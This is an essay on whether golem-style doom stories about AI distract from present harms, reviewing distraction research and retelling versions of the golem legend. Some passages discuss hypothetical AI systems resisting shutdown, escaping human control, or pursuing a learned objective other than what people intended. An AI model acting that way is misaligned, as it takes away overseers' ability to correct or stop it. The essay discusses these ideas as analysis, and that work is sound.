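# Do the golem and other popular myths about AI distract from more pressing risks?

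## The dispute and what would count as distraction

Popular stories about artificial intelligence (AI) tend to follow one of two plots. In one, a machine escapes its makers' control, as the golem does in some versions of the Jewish legend about a clay figure that comes to life. In the other, a machine saves humanity from disease, poverty or death. Critics say such stories draw public and political attention away from the harm AI already does. Defenders say the frightening stories have made people careful and may describe a real danger.

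Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, trace the dispute to a worry, already in print in 2016, that misguided fear of AI would send resources in unproductive directions. This worry became a public dispute after OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of 2022. In May 2023, leading AI scientists and company heads signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In September 2026, another round of extinction warnings reached television.

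The science writer Philip Ball summarised the critics' position in the title of an article he published that month, *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026). On the other side, the philosopher Huw Price, a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, disagreed with an editorial in the journal *Nature*. In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), he asked, "Why shouldn't we care about both kinds of AI risks"? He meant short-term and long-term risks, and he thought the connections between them deserved care too.

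Ball and Price do not quite contradict each other, because Ball complains about where attention goes and Price asks where it ought to go. Somebody could agree that both kinds of risk deserve care and still find that talk of one had crowded out the other. Critics also need not believe that AI is safe. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, told the television interviewer Anderson Cooper that the human species might not be here in five years. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, answered that AI has many real risks and already does harm, and that constant talk of the end of the world has made the situation worse.

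### The main terms

Existential risk is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) prefer to limit the term to extinction, because most of the public argument concerns that. They note that philosophers such as Toby Ord also include inescapable dystopias. They found that people on both sides of the debate use terms loosely. Joy Buolamwini, a critic, moves between lethal weapons, individual deaths and structural violence. Yoshua Bengio, who warns of disaster, seems to treat "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" as synonyms. Anyone who wants to count articles or poll answers first has to decide how to classify these terms.

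Swoboda and colleagues describe two routes to extinction. People could misuse AI or have an accident with it, for instance by making a pathogen that nobody can contain. Or an AI system could pursue goals that conflict with human interests and resist attempts to change or stop it. Runaway-machine stories depict the second route. The danger in them is usually called loss of control, which means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), more than 100 independent experts add that there must also be no clear path to regaining control. On evidence up to December 2025, they judged that AI systems at the time lacked the capabilities for this but were improving in relevant areas such as autonomous operation. Extinction does not require loss of control, because someone could build a weapon with the help of an AI system that obeyed every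 instruction.

Immediate harms are the damage AI does now or will probably do soon, such as biased decisions, misinformation, deepfakes, surveillance and job loss. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the use of AI for scams, blackmail and non-consensual intimate imagery as well documented, but adds that systematic data on how common and severe these harms are remains limited. So it is hard to say how much attention even these harms should get.

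A narrative is an account that links events, causes and responsible parties, whether in fiction, news or expert warnings. A myth is a widely shared traditional or popular story that people use to interpret AI, and calling it a myth does not mean that it is false. A frame is the choice of what to stress and what to leave out, which suggests what the problem is and who should act. For example, the evidence on jobs in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* can be framed in at least two ways. Studies in Denmark and the United States found no discernible effect of AI on overall employment, while other research found falling demand for young workers in some exposed occupations. A journalist could accurately lead with the national totals, which would suggest that there is little to fix, or with a 23-year-old copywriter affected by the falling demand, which would suggest that someone should act.

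The dispute also depends on what "pressing" means. It can mean sooner, more likely, worse, or easier to do something about now. A standard approach in risk management is to rank risks by how bad they would be, weighted by how likely they are, so a remote risk can rank above a present one if it is bad enough. Critics who call immediate harms more pressing usually mean that those harms are certain and already here. Defenders mostly accept this but deny that it settles the ranking. The two sides can therefore agree completely on where attention went and still disagree about whether that was a loss.

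### Strong and weak narratives

Bory, Natale and Katzenbach (2024), in *Strong and weak AI narratives*, sort stories by the kind of machine in them. A strong narrative gives AI human or superhuman faculties. Its typical subjects are chatbots that become conscious and superintelligence, a mind that greatly exceeds human performance in almost every domain. A weak narrative concerns a particular application, such as a voice assistant, a translation program or a chatbot that answers a company's complaints, and its consequences. The terms come from the philosopher John Searle, who in 1980 distinguished strong AI, a machine with an actual mind, from weak AI, a machine that performs tasks.

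Bory and colleagues discuss an episode that involves both kinds of narrative. In 2022 Google assigned an engineer, Blake Lemoine, to test its language model LaMDA for discriminatory and hateful speech so that the company could remove such speech before release. This was weak-narrative work on an immediate harm. During long conversations with the model, Lemoine became convinced that it was sentient, and the public debate that followed was about sentience.

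Both strong and weak narratives appear in fiction and in factual writing. Steven Soderbergh's film *Kimi* (2022), a thriller about voice assistants and surveillance, is a weak narrative, while plenty of news reports tell strong ones by describing existing software as if it were a person. Strong narratives can be hopeful as well as frightening, since a superintelligence that cures every disease is as strong as one that kills everybody. A machine in a story can also end the world without being intelligent. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, give the example of the doomsday device in *Dr. Strangelove*, which is little more than a tape that stores the circumstances in which the bombs go off.

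Tucker (2025), in *WHO and artificial intelligence*, warns against reading "weak" as "unimportant", and applies the scheme to eight documents in which the World Health Organization (WHO) looked ahead at new technologies between 2021 and 2024. Strong narratives were rare and appeared only in introductions, where they justified the urgency of the exercise. The pages that followed dealt with data quality, bias and poor infrastructure. In these documents, at least, strong narratives took very little space from practical problems. However, the WHO has its own reasons to prefer manageable uses of AI, and a parliament or a newspaper may behave differently.

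The scheme is slightly out of date. Bory and colleagues wrote in 2024 that all existing AI systems were domain-specific, but "narrow" is a poor description of general-purpose systems that write software, answer expert-level science questions and operate computers. A sober description of a current product can therefore now sound like a strong narrative.

### Four meanings of distraction

Hoes and Gilardi use "distraction hypothesis" for the claim that attention to existential risk reduces attention to immediate harms. Critics often mean something else by distraction, or several things at once, and evidence against one kind of distraction isn't evidence against the others. There are four kinds to distinguish: displacement, misdescription, diversion and discouragement.

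Displacement occurs when one risk gets less attention than it would have if nobody had discussed the other. In the standard example, given by Richards and colleagues, governments pass only a certain number of laws each year, academics have limited time, and funders have to pick priorities, so making extinction a global priority must take something away from work on privacy, biased decisions and the effect of AI on workers. To show displacement, a researcher must compare the attention a risk received with what it would have received otherwise. A decline in attention over time is not enough, because interest in a subject can fade for other reasons, and growth does not rule displacement out.

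Even when a story doesn't reduce the attention people give to AI's risks, it can distract by misdescription. It gives a wrong picture of how harm arises, so people look for the wrong causes and remedies. In the interviews behind *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, specialists complained that popular portrayals of AI keep the public from understanding what the technology can currently do. One observed that thought experiments about superintelligence are vivid and easy to talk about, but that this isn't evidence that the greatest risk lies there. Richards and colleagues give an example from policy. Limits on the open release of AI models make sense if the danger is an autonomous system spreading through networks, but the same limits may hinder rules that promote transparency or prevent monopolies.

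Researchers could test for misdescription by asking people who have encountered a story what causes a given harm, who is responsible and what would prevent it, then comparing their answers with what investigators know. This works for wrongful decisions by a benefits algorithm. It works much less well for superintelligence, because the two sides disagree about the causal facts.

Diversion is the deliberate promotion of a story to draw attention away from harms its promoter would have to answer for. The linguist Emily Bender made this charge in a BBC article of May 2026, according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). She said AI companies tell the public to "look over here" and never mind the environmental destruction and the exploitation of labour. Ball comes close to the same charge in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*,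 which argues that the AI industry itself has imposed the extinction story.

A company may benefit from a story without having spread it for that reason. A study from outside the AI debate illustrates how far statistics can support an accusation of deliberate distraction. *Using the president's tweets to understand political diversion* (Lewandowsky, Jetter and Ecker, 2020) compared Donald Trump's tweets during his first two years in office with coverage by the *New York Times* and ABC News of the Mueller investigation into Russian interference in the 2016 election. On days with more coverage, Trump tweeted more about China, jobs and immigration. Each extra ABC headline about the investigation was associated with about 0.2 more mentions of those topics. Each extra mention was in turn associated with nearly 0.5 fewer occurrences of "Russia" or "Mueller" in the next day's *Times*, though this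 association was only borderline statistically significant. When the researchers repeated the analysis with coverage of harmless subjects such as skiing and gardening, the pattern almost disappeared.

Lewandowsky and colleagues still concluded that they could not infer intent and that the associations might not be causal. To study AI companies in the same way, researchers would check whether a company's warnings that AI threatens humanity cluster after bad news about its products, whether coverage of the bad news then drops, and whether the same pattern is absent after neutral news. Even if they found all three, they would have shown only that the warnings fit the pattern of a diversion. Proving that executives intended one would require internal documents or testimony.

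A story discourages people when it leaves them feeling that nothing can be done. Coxon's remark about the next five years could have discouraged viewers or moved them to act. One viewer might write to a legislator, while another might decide that the matter is out of everybody's hands and stop reading about AI altogether, including about deepfakes. A poll that measured only worry would not distinguish between them, since the viewer who gave up may well be the more worried. Researchers would have to ask whether people believe action can help, and then check whether they act.

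### Where attention can be lost

Attention also takes several forms, each with different limits. People may have a limited capacity for worry, which psychologists call a "finite pool of worry", but any such limit is soft. News space depends on pages, airtime and reporters' hours, and editors can expand it when a subject is popular. The political agenda is more limited, because committee time and legislative sessions are short. Money and talent are the most limited. A grant that pays for research on superintelligence does not also pay for an audit of facial recognition, and a doctoral student writes only one thesis.

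Evidence about distraction in one of these places does not establish whether it occurs in the others. Hoes and Gilardi found in survey experiments that headlines about existential risk did not reduce participants' concern about immediate harms. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats this finding as evidence against distraction among individuals, but leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas can create a "visibility gap" around documented harms. Both could be right, since voters may keep worrying about deepfakes while the ministry that should deal with them moves its staff to other work.

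Politicians have worried in particular about the policy agenda. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the UK House of Lords called fears about threats to human existence exaggerated and said that they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems such as cyberattacks and disinformation, though its committee would not rule out catastrophe. This warning shows that legislators thought such distraction was possible. Finding out whether it happened would require looking at how they spent their time.

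The four places also affect one another. Lewandowsky and colleagues cite a field experiment in the United States in which local papers ran stories on chosen subjects at randomly chosen times, and public discussion of those subjects rose by more than 60%. So losing news coverage of a risk could reduce public concern about it some weeks later, and an experiment in which people see five headlines and answer questions immediately afterwards would not detect that.

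### An invented newspaper

It is hard to tell from article counts whether coverage of extinction displaces coverage of immediate harms. Suppose a newspaper runs 1,000 articles about AI in one year, 300 of them on immediate harms. The next year, after a wave of extinction warnings, it runs 2,000, of which 500 are on immediate harms. A critic could correctly point out that the share on immediate harms fell from 30% to 25%, and a defender could correctly reply that the number rose by 200. Neither figure shows whether displacement occurred, because that depends on how many articles on immediate harms the paper would have run without the extinction coverage.

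| Articles on immediate harms without the doom coverage (supposed) | Articles that appeared | Effect of the doom coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 650 | 500 | 150 lost |
| 500 | 500 | none |
| 400 | 500 | 100 gained |

If the figure is 650, perhaps because the products were causing more trouble that year, then the doom coverage displaced 150 articles even though the number went up. If it is 400, the doom coverage led to 100 articles that nobody would otherwise have commissioned, even though the share went down. Whether displacement occurred therefore depends on how many articles would have appeared without the doom coverage, not on whether their share or number rose or fell.

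Share and amount are both still useful measures. The share matters to readers with fixed reading time. A subscriber who reads 100 of the newspaper's AI articles a year, picked at random, will read about 30 on immediate harms in the first year and about 25 in the second. A civil servant who collects every article on biased algorithms benefits from the larger amount, because there are more articles to use than before.

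Nobody can observe the 650, so researchers have to estimate it, for example from similar newspapers that gave the warnings little space, or from the earlier trend and the number of AI incidents there were to report. Each method depends on its own assumptions, and a dispute about displacement will often be a dispute about the estimate.

### Substitutes and complements

The displacement claim treats worries about AI as what economists call substitutes, goods like butter and margarine, where more demand for one means less for the other. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who takes existential risk very seriously, argues that they are usually complements, like printers and ink, for which demand rises together. Showing people a new danger in something seldom makes its other dangers look smaller, and more often makes them more suspicious of the thing as a whole. Mowshowitz thinks people should by default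 disbelieve claims that concern about one thing distracts from concern about another, partly because such claims are used to pressure others into dropping a subject.

Mowshowitz lists several exceptions to this argument. When the budget for reducing harm is fixed, people have to choose which harms to address. Some remedies work on present systems but would fail on stronger ones, so effort spent on them does little for the long term. If someone gives five reasons for concern, an opponent may attack the weakest and ignore the other four. Mowshowitz thinks the sharpest conflicts are between different existential dangers. Measures that keep AI out of the hands of a few powerful people can make it harder to keep AI under anyone's control, and measures that keep AI under control can make it easier for a few people to dominate it.

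Swoboda and colleagues reach a similar position from a more neutral starting point. They doubt that attention is zero-sum, meaning that one risk can gain only what another loses, but they allow that there may be some trade-offs. For example, removing bias and toxicity from training data is a sensible priority on some accounts of present harm but may be useless on some accounts of existential risk. Other measures address both kinds of risk. Richards and colleagues, who argue the critics' side, expect nearly everyone to agree that autonomous AI should stay out of the nuclear chain of command.

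Mowshowitz is probably right about worry, since a general distrust of AI can spread from one danger to another without reducing concern about the first. The case is weaker for research budgets, where the exception about fixed resources usually applies. Fear of extinction could also raise concern about biased algorithms without the reverse being true. Even if worries reinforce each other, a public that has become more anxious about every kind of AI may still blame the wrong causes.

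### Risks that belong on both sides

The two kinds of risk are often hard to tell apart. In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts to assess 24 AI risks for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They used the Delphi method, with three rounds in which panel members answered anonymously, saw one another's reasons and could revise their ratings. The panel gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic results within five years if existing practices continued. It expected false information to be among the five most severe. The panel's estimate of the chance of catastrophic results from inequality and unemployment stayed above 10% even if governments and companies took practical precautions.

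Critics routinely list these as immediate harms. But the study counted an outcome as catastrophic if, for example, it caused more than a million deaths or more than 100 billion dollars of damage, and a loss of 100 billion dollars is far less severe than the end of humanity. The percentages are also averages of what experts believe and are not based on a record of past cases. The study does show that many specialists think familiar harms could be disastrous, so a harm isn't necessarily small because it is already present.

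*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that systems far short of superintelligence can raise existential risk from already known sources. Richards and colleagues mention unexpected behaviour by AI in nuclear strike technology, which they think is more likely with a flawed, not very intelligent system than with a brilliant one. Cyberattacks are a clearer example of the overlap between present and existential risks, since criminal groups already use AI for them and the same capability could be used for something far worse.

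Loss of control can itself refer to near-term or distant risks. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes cases in which people passively cede control, and cases in which AI systems gradually gain economic, cultural and governmental influence. According to Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers*, some definitions implicitly include failures that already occur in current systems, while others implicitly require something close to superintelligence. Apollo's own scheme grades cases as deviation, bounded loss of control or strict loss of control. If a bank can no longer explain or easily reverse its automated lending decisions, that might fall somewhere on this scale and also count as an immediate harm.

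How a researcher classifies articles can change the result. If 100 of the invented newspaper's 500 articles on immediate harms in the second year concerned AI-assisted cyberattacks, and a researcher moved them to the existential column, the share of immediate harms in that year would be 20% instead of 25%, even though the coverage was the same. Evidence of distraction that disappears when such articles are moved is a product of the classification. It is safer to count articles that fit both headings under both, and to report the result with and without them.

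## The golem legend and what its versions warn of

In the oldest golem stories, the creature harms nobody, and in later ones it goes wrong in several quite different ways. Writers on AI often treat the legend as an early warning about machines that escape their makers. Anyone who uses it to argue about AI has to choose a version, and that choice largely determines the conclusion.

### Before the golem was dangerous

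The Hebrew word *golem* appears once in the Bible, in Psalm 139, where scholars translate it as "unformed substance" or "embryo". The first artificial man in Jewish writing comes from the Talmud, the central collection of rabbinic law and debate. In it, a scholar called Rava says that the righteous could create a world if they wished, and that only their sins prevent it. Rava then makes a man and sends him to a colleague, Rabbi Zeira. Zeira talks to the man, gets no answer, realises that another scholar must have made him, and tells him to return to his dust.

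Ambrus (2020), in *The Golem Legend and the Enigma of Facebook*, points out that the Talmud treats making an artificial man as entirely permitted. The man's only defect is that he cannot speak, and Zeira gets rid of him with one sentence. Later rabbis worried that if the creature was human, Zeira had committed murder. In the early eighteenth century Rabbi Zevi Ashkenazi decided that it was not human, since no woman had given birth to it, and that a golem could not count towards the quorum for communal prayer. In the late nineteenth century Rabbi Gershon Hanokh Leiner replied that Adam had no mother either, and that a maker without sin might have produced a complete human being. This debate has little to do with danger and resembles the present argument about whether a machine could be a person, such as the one that followed Blake Lemoine's conversations with LaMDA.

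In the Middle Ages, Jewish mystics in southern Germany tried to make golems. Their manual was the *Sefer Yetzirah*, or Book of Creation, written between the third and sixth centuries, in which God creates the universe by combining the 22 letters of the Hebrew alphabet. In a recipe translated in Sefaria's *The Golem*, the student purifies himself, puts on white clothes and works with two or three others. They take soil from a mountain where nobody has ever ploughed, knead it with fresh water into a body, and go through the letter combinations limb by limb.

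According to Jewish Museum Berlin's *Golem*, these mystics hoped to come closer to God, and the procedure mattered more to them than any use the golem might have. The Jewish Chronicle reports that Gershom Scholem, the leading historian of Jewish mysticism, thought the golem lived only as long as its maker's ecstasy lasted. Jewish Virtual Library describes a twelfth-century commentary in which sages create a calf by contemplating the book. Their mistake is wanting to use the creature, and they forget everything they have learned when they want to eat it.

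The rite's risks fell on the people who performed it, since even a small error could injure them. In one early thirteenth-century text, the golem also warns its makers that they may end up replacing God as the supreme creator, then suggests that they destroy it.

### The golem of Chełm

The golem became a servant in the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries. By Ambrus's account, people began to say in the first half of the seventeenth century that it could endanger its master. The stories centered on Rabbi Eliyahu of Chełm, who lived in Poland in the sixteenth century. A Polish manuscript from between 1630 and 1660 reports only that his golem did hard work for him for a long time. The danger first appears in a letter that Christoph Arnold, a Christian scholar, wrote in 1674.

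In Arnold's account, Polish Jews make a man of clay and speak the name of God over it. The golem cannot talk, but it understands orders and does all kinds of housework. It may not leave the house. They write *emeth*, which means truth, on its forehead. The golem starts small and grows every day until it is bigger than anybody in the household. To stop it, they rub out the first letter, which leaves *meth*, meaning dead, and the golem collapses into clay. Eliyahu let his golem grow so tall that he could no longer reach its forehead. He ordered it to take off his boots, and when it bent down he erased the letter. The clay fell on him and crushed him.

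Rabbi Jacob Emden, Zevi Ashkenazi's son and a descendant of Eliyahu, told a version with a milder ending in the eighteenth century. In it, the rabbi saw the golem growing and feared that it would destroy the universe. He managed to remove the holy name from its forehead and was left with a scarred face. This is about as close as the older tradition comes to existential risk. Arnold's version had more influence on literature because Jakob Grimm, the collector of fairy tales, published it in a German journal in 1808.

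### How the story came to Prague

The best-known golem legend is about Judah Loew, a Prague rabbi also called the Maharal, who died in 1609. *Golem Revival* (Leviant, 2008) notes that neither Loew's works nor those of his contemporaries and disciples mention a golem. The connection first appears in print more than two centuries after his death. Historians long gave the date as 1837, when Berthold Auerbach included the legend in a novel about Spinoza. *The Golem, the Ghost, and the Rose* (Dekel and Gurley, 2025) traces the connection to an 1834 novel by Seligmann Kohn.

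Kohn tells the golem story in a footnote about Prague's Old New Synagogue. On the Main Line's *The real new earliest known source in print for the Golem* (2011) paraphrases it. Loew brings the golem to life with a slip of paper bearing God's name. He must change the slip for the Sabbath, but one Friday evening he forgets. As the congregation sings the psalm that begins the Sabbath, the golem becomes violent and the whole building sways, but nobody dies. Loew interrupts the service and changes the slip, the golem calms down, and the congregation resumes its prayers. The footnote adds that the people of Prague still commemorate the event with a 15-minute pause after the psalm.

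Later versions were more violent. In the 1840s Leopold Weisel, a collector of Jewish folk tales, published an account in which the forgotten golem throws rocks, uproots trees and tears down houses. The frightened rabbi then puts it to sleep for good. The Jewish Museum Berlin says that the Chełm story was as popular as the Prague one during the nineteenth century, and that the Prague version displaced it only around 1900.

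People explaining how the rampage became famous usually name the Yiddish writer I. L. Peretz, the novelist Gustav Meyrink and the film director Paul Wegener, but each told a rather different story. The museum attributes the boulders and uprooted trees to Peretz's tale of 1890, but they match Weisel's plot. In the passage printed in Posen Library's *The Golem*, Peretz's tale opens with attackers about to murder everyone in the ghetto. Rabbi Loew's golem goes out to fight them and does not stop. By Friday noon it has killed so many people that the head of the community complains to Loew that no gentile will be left to light the Sabbath fires, and Loew calls the golem back by singing a psalm.

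Meyrink's novel, published as a book in 1915, made the golem and Prague famous among non-Jewish readers. Yet the golem appears in it only briefly, as a ghostly figure that returns to the alleys of the Jewish quarter every 33 years. Wegener made three golem films between 1915 and 1920 and played the creature himself. In the last one, the rabbi's assistant reactivates the golem to get rid of a rival in love. The golem kills the rival and sets the house on fire before a little girl stops it by pulling the amulet from its chest.

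In 1909, between Peretz's version and Meyrink's, Yudl Rosenberg, a rabbi in Warsaw, published a book of stories in which the golem never gets out of control. He claimed that Loew's son-in-law had written them. Jewish Action's *The Adventure of the Maharal of Prague in London* calls the book a literary hoax, partly because it features a cardinal of Prague who never existed, but adds that the tradition of Loew's golem is older than Rosenberg. Leviant says that the golem did only domestic work in earlier tales. Peretz had already sent it out to fight, but Rosenberg made protection its regular role. His golem, named Joseph, helps Loew expose people who accuse Jews of murdering Christians for their blood, an accusation still current in parts of eastern Europe when Rosenberg wrote. Joseph always obeys, and when the king bans the accusation, Loew no longer needs him and lays him to rest in the synagogue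 attic.

### Does any golem obey too literally?

Many people who write about AI remember another version, in which the golem follows its instructions exactly and causes a disaster. Luke Muehlhauser and Louie Helm, in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (2012), use the name "Golem Genie" for an imaginary machine that follows instructions precisely. Their example of a golem that polishes a dish until it is as thin as paper comes from a 1996 comic fantasy novel by Terry Pratchett. At least one reader looked for a traditional source, found none, and suggested that people were confusing the golem with the Sorcerer's Apprentice.

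Some golem stories are of this kind, but they seem to be recent. In Jewish Magazine's *The Golem and the Passover Connection*, Loew's wife is busy with the Passover meal and tells the golem to pour water from the bucket into the barrel. She doesn't say when to stop, and it floods the kitchen. Atlanta Jewish Times' *The Golem of Prague* has a similar flood, and also an episode in which the golem catches fish all day. When somebody tells it that there are too many, it empties the whole basket back into the lake. Both versions place these comic episodes in the life of a golem that Loew made to protect the Jews, as in Rosenberg's book. This suggests, but does not prove, that the episodes are no older than the twentieth century.

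A children's version has porridge instead of water. Going Medieval's *On AI and the golem*, by the historian Eleanor Janega, retells it from a picture book by Peter Sís. The golem cooks for the hungry. One Friday, Loew forgets to switch it off, and a greedy boy who has watched it work orders more porridge but does not know how to make it stop. Porridge runs down the street and under the synagogue doors, and Loew leads the congregation to higher ground. Everybody has to eat porridge for weeks afterwards. Janega compares the tale to the Sorcerer's Apprentice. The plot is almost the same as in Goethe's poem, where an apprentice enchants a broom to fetch water and forgets the words that would stop it.

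The doubt is mostly justified. No version from Chełm depends on a badly worded order, and neither do the early Prague versions by Kohn and Weisel. Peretz comes closest among the older writers, since his golem carries on with a task it should have finished, but nobody in his story misphrases anything.

### Which argument each version resembles

| Version | What goes wrong | Similar argument about AI |
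|---|---|---|
| Talmud | The man cannot speak | Whether a machine can be a person |
| Medieval rites | The makers err, or take God's place | Whether people should attempt this at all |
| Chełm | The golem outgrows its off switch | Systems may become too powerful to stop |
| Prague, 1834 and 1840s | The rabbi forgets a routine shutdown | Human supervision lapses |
| Peretz, 1890 | The golem keeps killing after the rescue | A machine pursues a goal without limit |
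| Rosenberg, 1909 | Nothing | A powerful system can remain a tool |
| Wegener, 1920 | A jealous assistant misuses it | People use AI to harm others |
| Water and porridge tales | It follows a careless order | Machines do what people say, not what they mean |

The golem of Chełm is the version that best matches fears of losing control of AI. The rabbi knows how to switch the golem off, but it grows until he can't reach the switch. The lesson is to use the switch early, which is roughly what people who want to slow down AI development recommend. But the golem never resists. It bends down to take off the rabbi's boots as ordered, and its weight crushes him. Many current warnings, by contrast, assume that an AI system with its own goals would try to stop people from shutting it down. The early golem stories offer little support for that assumption, because their golem has no plans.

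The Sabbath story in Kohn's version is about routine supervision. The off switch works, but Loew forgets to use it, then fixes the problem within minutes. Hospital staff who stopped checking a diagnostic program's recommendations would be making the same mistake, and they could make it without a superintelligence or a new kind of machine. The Wegener film also fits an immediate harm at least as well as a distant one, since people who make deepfakes of their former partners are much more like the assistant than the rabbi.

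These resemblances are not evidence about AI. Whether the golem in a story grows or, like Rosenberg's Joseph, stays obedient has no bearing on how likely AI systems are to become uncontrollable. The versions matter to the dispute about distraction because they direct attention to different causes. A reader who knows only Weisel's rampage will probably worry that the machine will turn violent, while a reader of Kohn's footnote might ask who was supposed to change the slip.

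### Wiener's literal-minded machines

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, took up the legend in his short 1964 book *God and Golem, Inc*. He calls the machine the modern counterpart of the golem of Prague but otherwise hardly mentions the golem. His examples of magic going wrong are the Sorcerer's Apprentice and W. W. Jacobs's horror story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a couple are given a talisman that grants wishes and wish for £200. Soon a man from the factory where their son works comes to tell them that he has died in an accident there and that the company is offering £200 in sympathy.

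Wiener's explanation is that magic is literal-minded and grants what people ask for, not what they should have asked for or what they intended. He expected automation to be literal-minded too, especially in machines that learn, by which he meant systems that adjust their own methods to score better on some measure of success. His main example was a program by Arthur Samuel of IBM, which improved at checkers through its own experience. Literal-mindedness causes no trouble in checkers, because winning is all anybody wants and the rules define it exactly.

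The trouble starts when the measure of success leaves out something people care about. Wiener argued that if a machine learns from war games and its definition of victory does not mention survival, it will pursue victory even if that means exterminating its own side. He suspected that the United States and the Soviet Union were considering using learning machines to decide when to launch nuclear weapons. There were no experts who could check the definition of victory, because nobody had fought a war in which both sides used nuclear weapons.

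People also ask each other for the wrong things, but they usually compare the results so far with what they wanted and change course in time. Wiener worried that a machine could take over this checking as well, so that nobody could inspect its work until it had reached the final goal. The designers would then have to foresee every step. He wrote that he would hate to ride in the first self-steering car unless it had a handle that let him take over before it hit a tree. Failsafe devices, which make a machine break down harmlessly, did not reassure him much, because engineers can build them only against dangers they have already recognised.

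Arbesman, in *The Monkey's Paw*, reads this passage as an early discussion of AI alignment, the problem of getting AI to do what people actually want. Later writers on the subject often make the same point with King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold. One objection is that modern language models understand intentions much better than an enchanted broom does. A chatbot would understand that the parents wanted their son alive. This weakens the fairy tales more than it weakens Wiener's argument, which is about the measure a machine learns to score well on. A system can understand what people meant and still have learned to pursue something else.

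Wiener did not think this remote danger made present ones less important. His preface says unemployment caused by automation had already become a vital problem. He warned that a medical diagnosis machine left to work without doctors would sooner or later cause many deaths. He thought a human expert should select and correct the output of translation machines, and so teach them. He also attacked people he called gadget worshippers, who admire machines partly because machines let them avoid responsibility for dangerous decisions. A welfare office that blames its software for wrongly refusing benefits would fit that description. Wiener covers extinction, job loss and evasion of responsibility in the same few chapters, and he attributes much of this to a failure to decide carefully what a machine is for and who checks it.

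### Scholem names a computer

Scholem's use of the legend was more playful. When he heard that the Weizmann Institute in Rehovot, Israel, had completed a new computer, he suggested calling it Golem Aleph, after the first letter of the Hebrew alphabet. Chaim Pekeris, who had led the work on the machine's predecessor, agreed on the condition that Scholem come to the dedication and explain the name. The National Library of Israel's *The Maharal's Robot* describes the speech Scholem gave on 17 June 1965.

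Scholem said that the mystics had animated their golem with 22 letters, while the computer needed only zero and one, and he thought the mystics would have welcomed the simplification. He also noticed where the comparison failed. The golem of the legend grew, while computers would shrink as engineers improved them. He doubted that the golem of Prague could have corrected its mistakes, but the new one seemed able to learn, and he congratulated its makers on that. He ended by telling the machine and its creator, "develop peacefully and don't destroy the world." It was a joke at a ceremony, and it is hard to believe that it made anyone in the audience less interested in practical problems. But it shows that by 1965 the golem already suggested the end of the world, even to a scholar who knew that the medieval mystics had never wanted that.

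### Must the story point towards doom?

People have often told the legend as a story of hope. In 1938 the journalist Egon Erwin Kisch, who claimed to be descended from Loew, wrote that the Jews could use a golem against the Nazis. Global Voices' *The Golem* describes the creature as a forerunner of comic-book superheroes, including Superman and the Hulk, many of whose creators came from Jewish immigrant families. Even in the AI debate, the golem does not have to stand for a threat of extinction.

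Ambrus applies the golem legend to Facebook. He prefers the golem to Frankenstein's monster because the monster reasons, suffers and rebels, while the golem is an obedient tool that still gets out of control. Facebook's managers direct its algorithms, but every rule they add also gives the system more power. His examples are the leak of data from 50 million profiles to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica and Russian interference in the 2016 American election. People misused the platform in both cases, so these examples illustrate a golem in the wrong hands more clearly than one out of control. Ambrus partly concedes this when he says that blaming bad actors is not entirely wrong. He uses the golem to describe surveillance and manipulation that have already happened.

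Janega goes further and uses the legend to criticize the people who warn of extinction. In Going Medieval, she borrows the historian Moshe Idel's idea that golem stories supported a hierarchy, since only those with deep knowledge of Hebrew could work such magic. Janega argues that the AI experts who signed the 2023 extinction statement were likewise claiming to be a priestly class with secret knowledge that everyone else must fear and obey, and that this helps to justify their companies' valuations. She contrasts their warning with AI's water use and with chatbots that have encouraged young people to harm themselves. She compares the flood of porridge to the mass of worthless AI-generated pictures and text on the internet, and takes both the porridge tale and the Sabbath story to mean that a person has to watch an automaton the entire time.

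She alleges a diversion, but a reading of a legend cannot prove one, and many of the signatories may simply have believed what they signed. Her claim that AI does nothing good or useful is also plainly wrong by now, which matters because a useless machine could just be switched off and would need no supervision. Her essay does show that a golem story can easily express a complaint about immediate harms, so any distraction must come from how people use the legend rather than from the legend itself.

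The golem is now used more narrowly as a metaphor for AI. In The Paris Review in 2018, the computer scientist and novelist Zachary Mason named two main stories about AI. One was Pinocchio, the machine that longs to be human. The other was the Golem, by which he meant *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* and every film in which a machine has "gone rogue". He objected that both stories give machines human motives, such as a wish to build an empire. His objection holds for those films but not for the golem of Chełm, which did housework and had no wishes.

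The historian Yuval Noah Harari makes a more serious complaint about such stories in *Nexus* (2024). He discusses the Sorcerer's Apprentice and the Greek myth of Phaethon, who insists on driving the sun god's chariot and loses control of it. In both, one person gains enormous power and misuses it through pride or greed, so the fault appears to lie in individual character. Harari argues that such power comes from large numbers of people working together rather than from any individual alone, and that the reasons they misuse it lie in the institutions and information networks that connect them. He also dislikes the endings, in which a god or a master sorcerer stops the damage, because they encourage people to wait for a rescuer.

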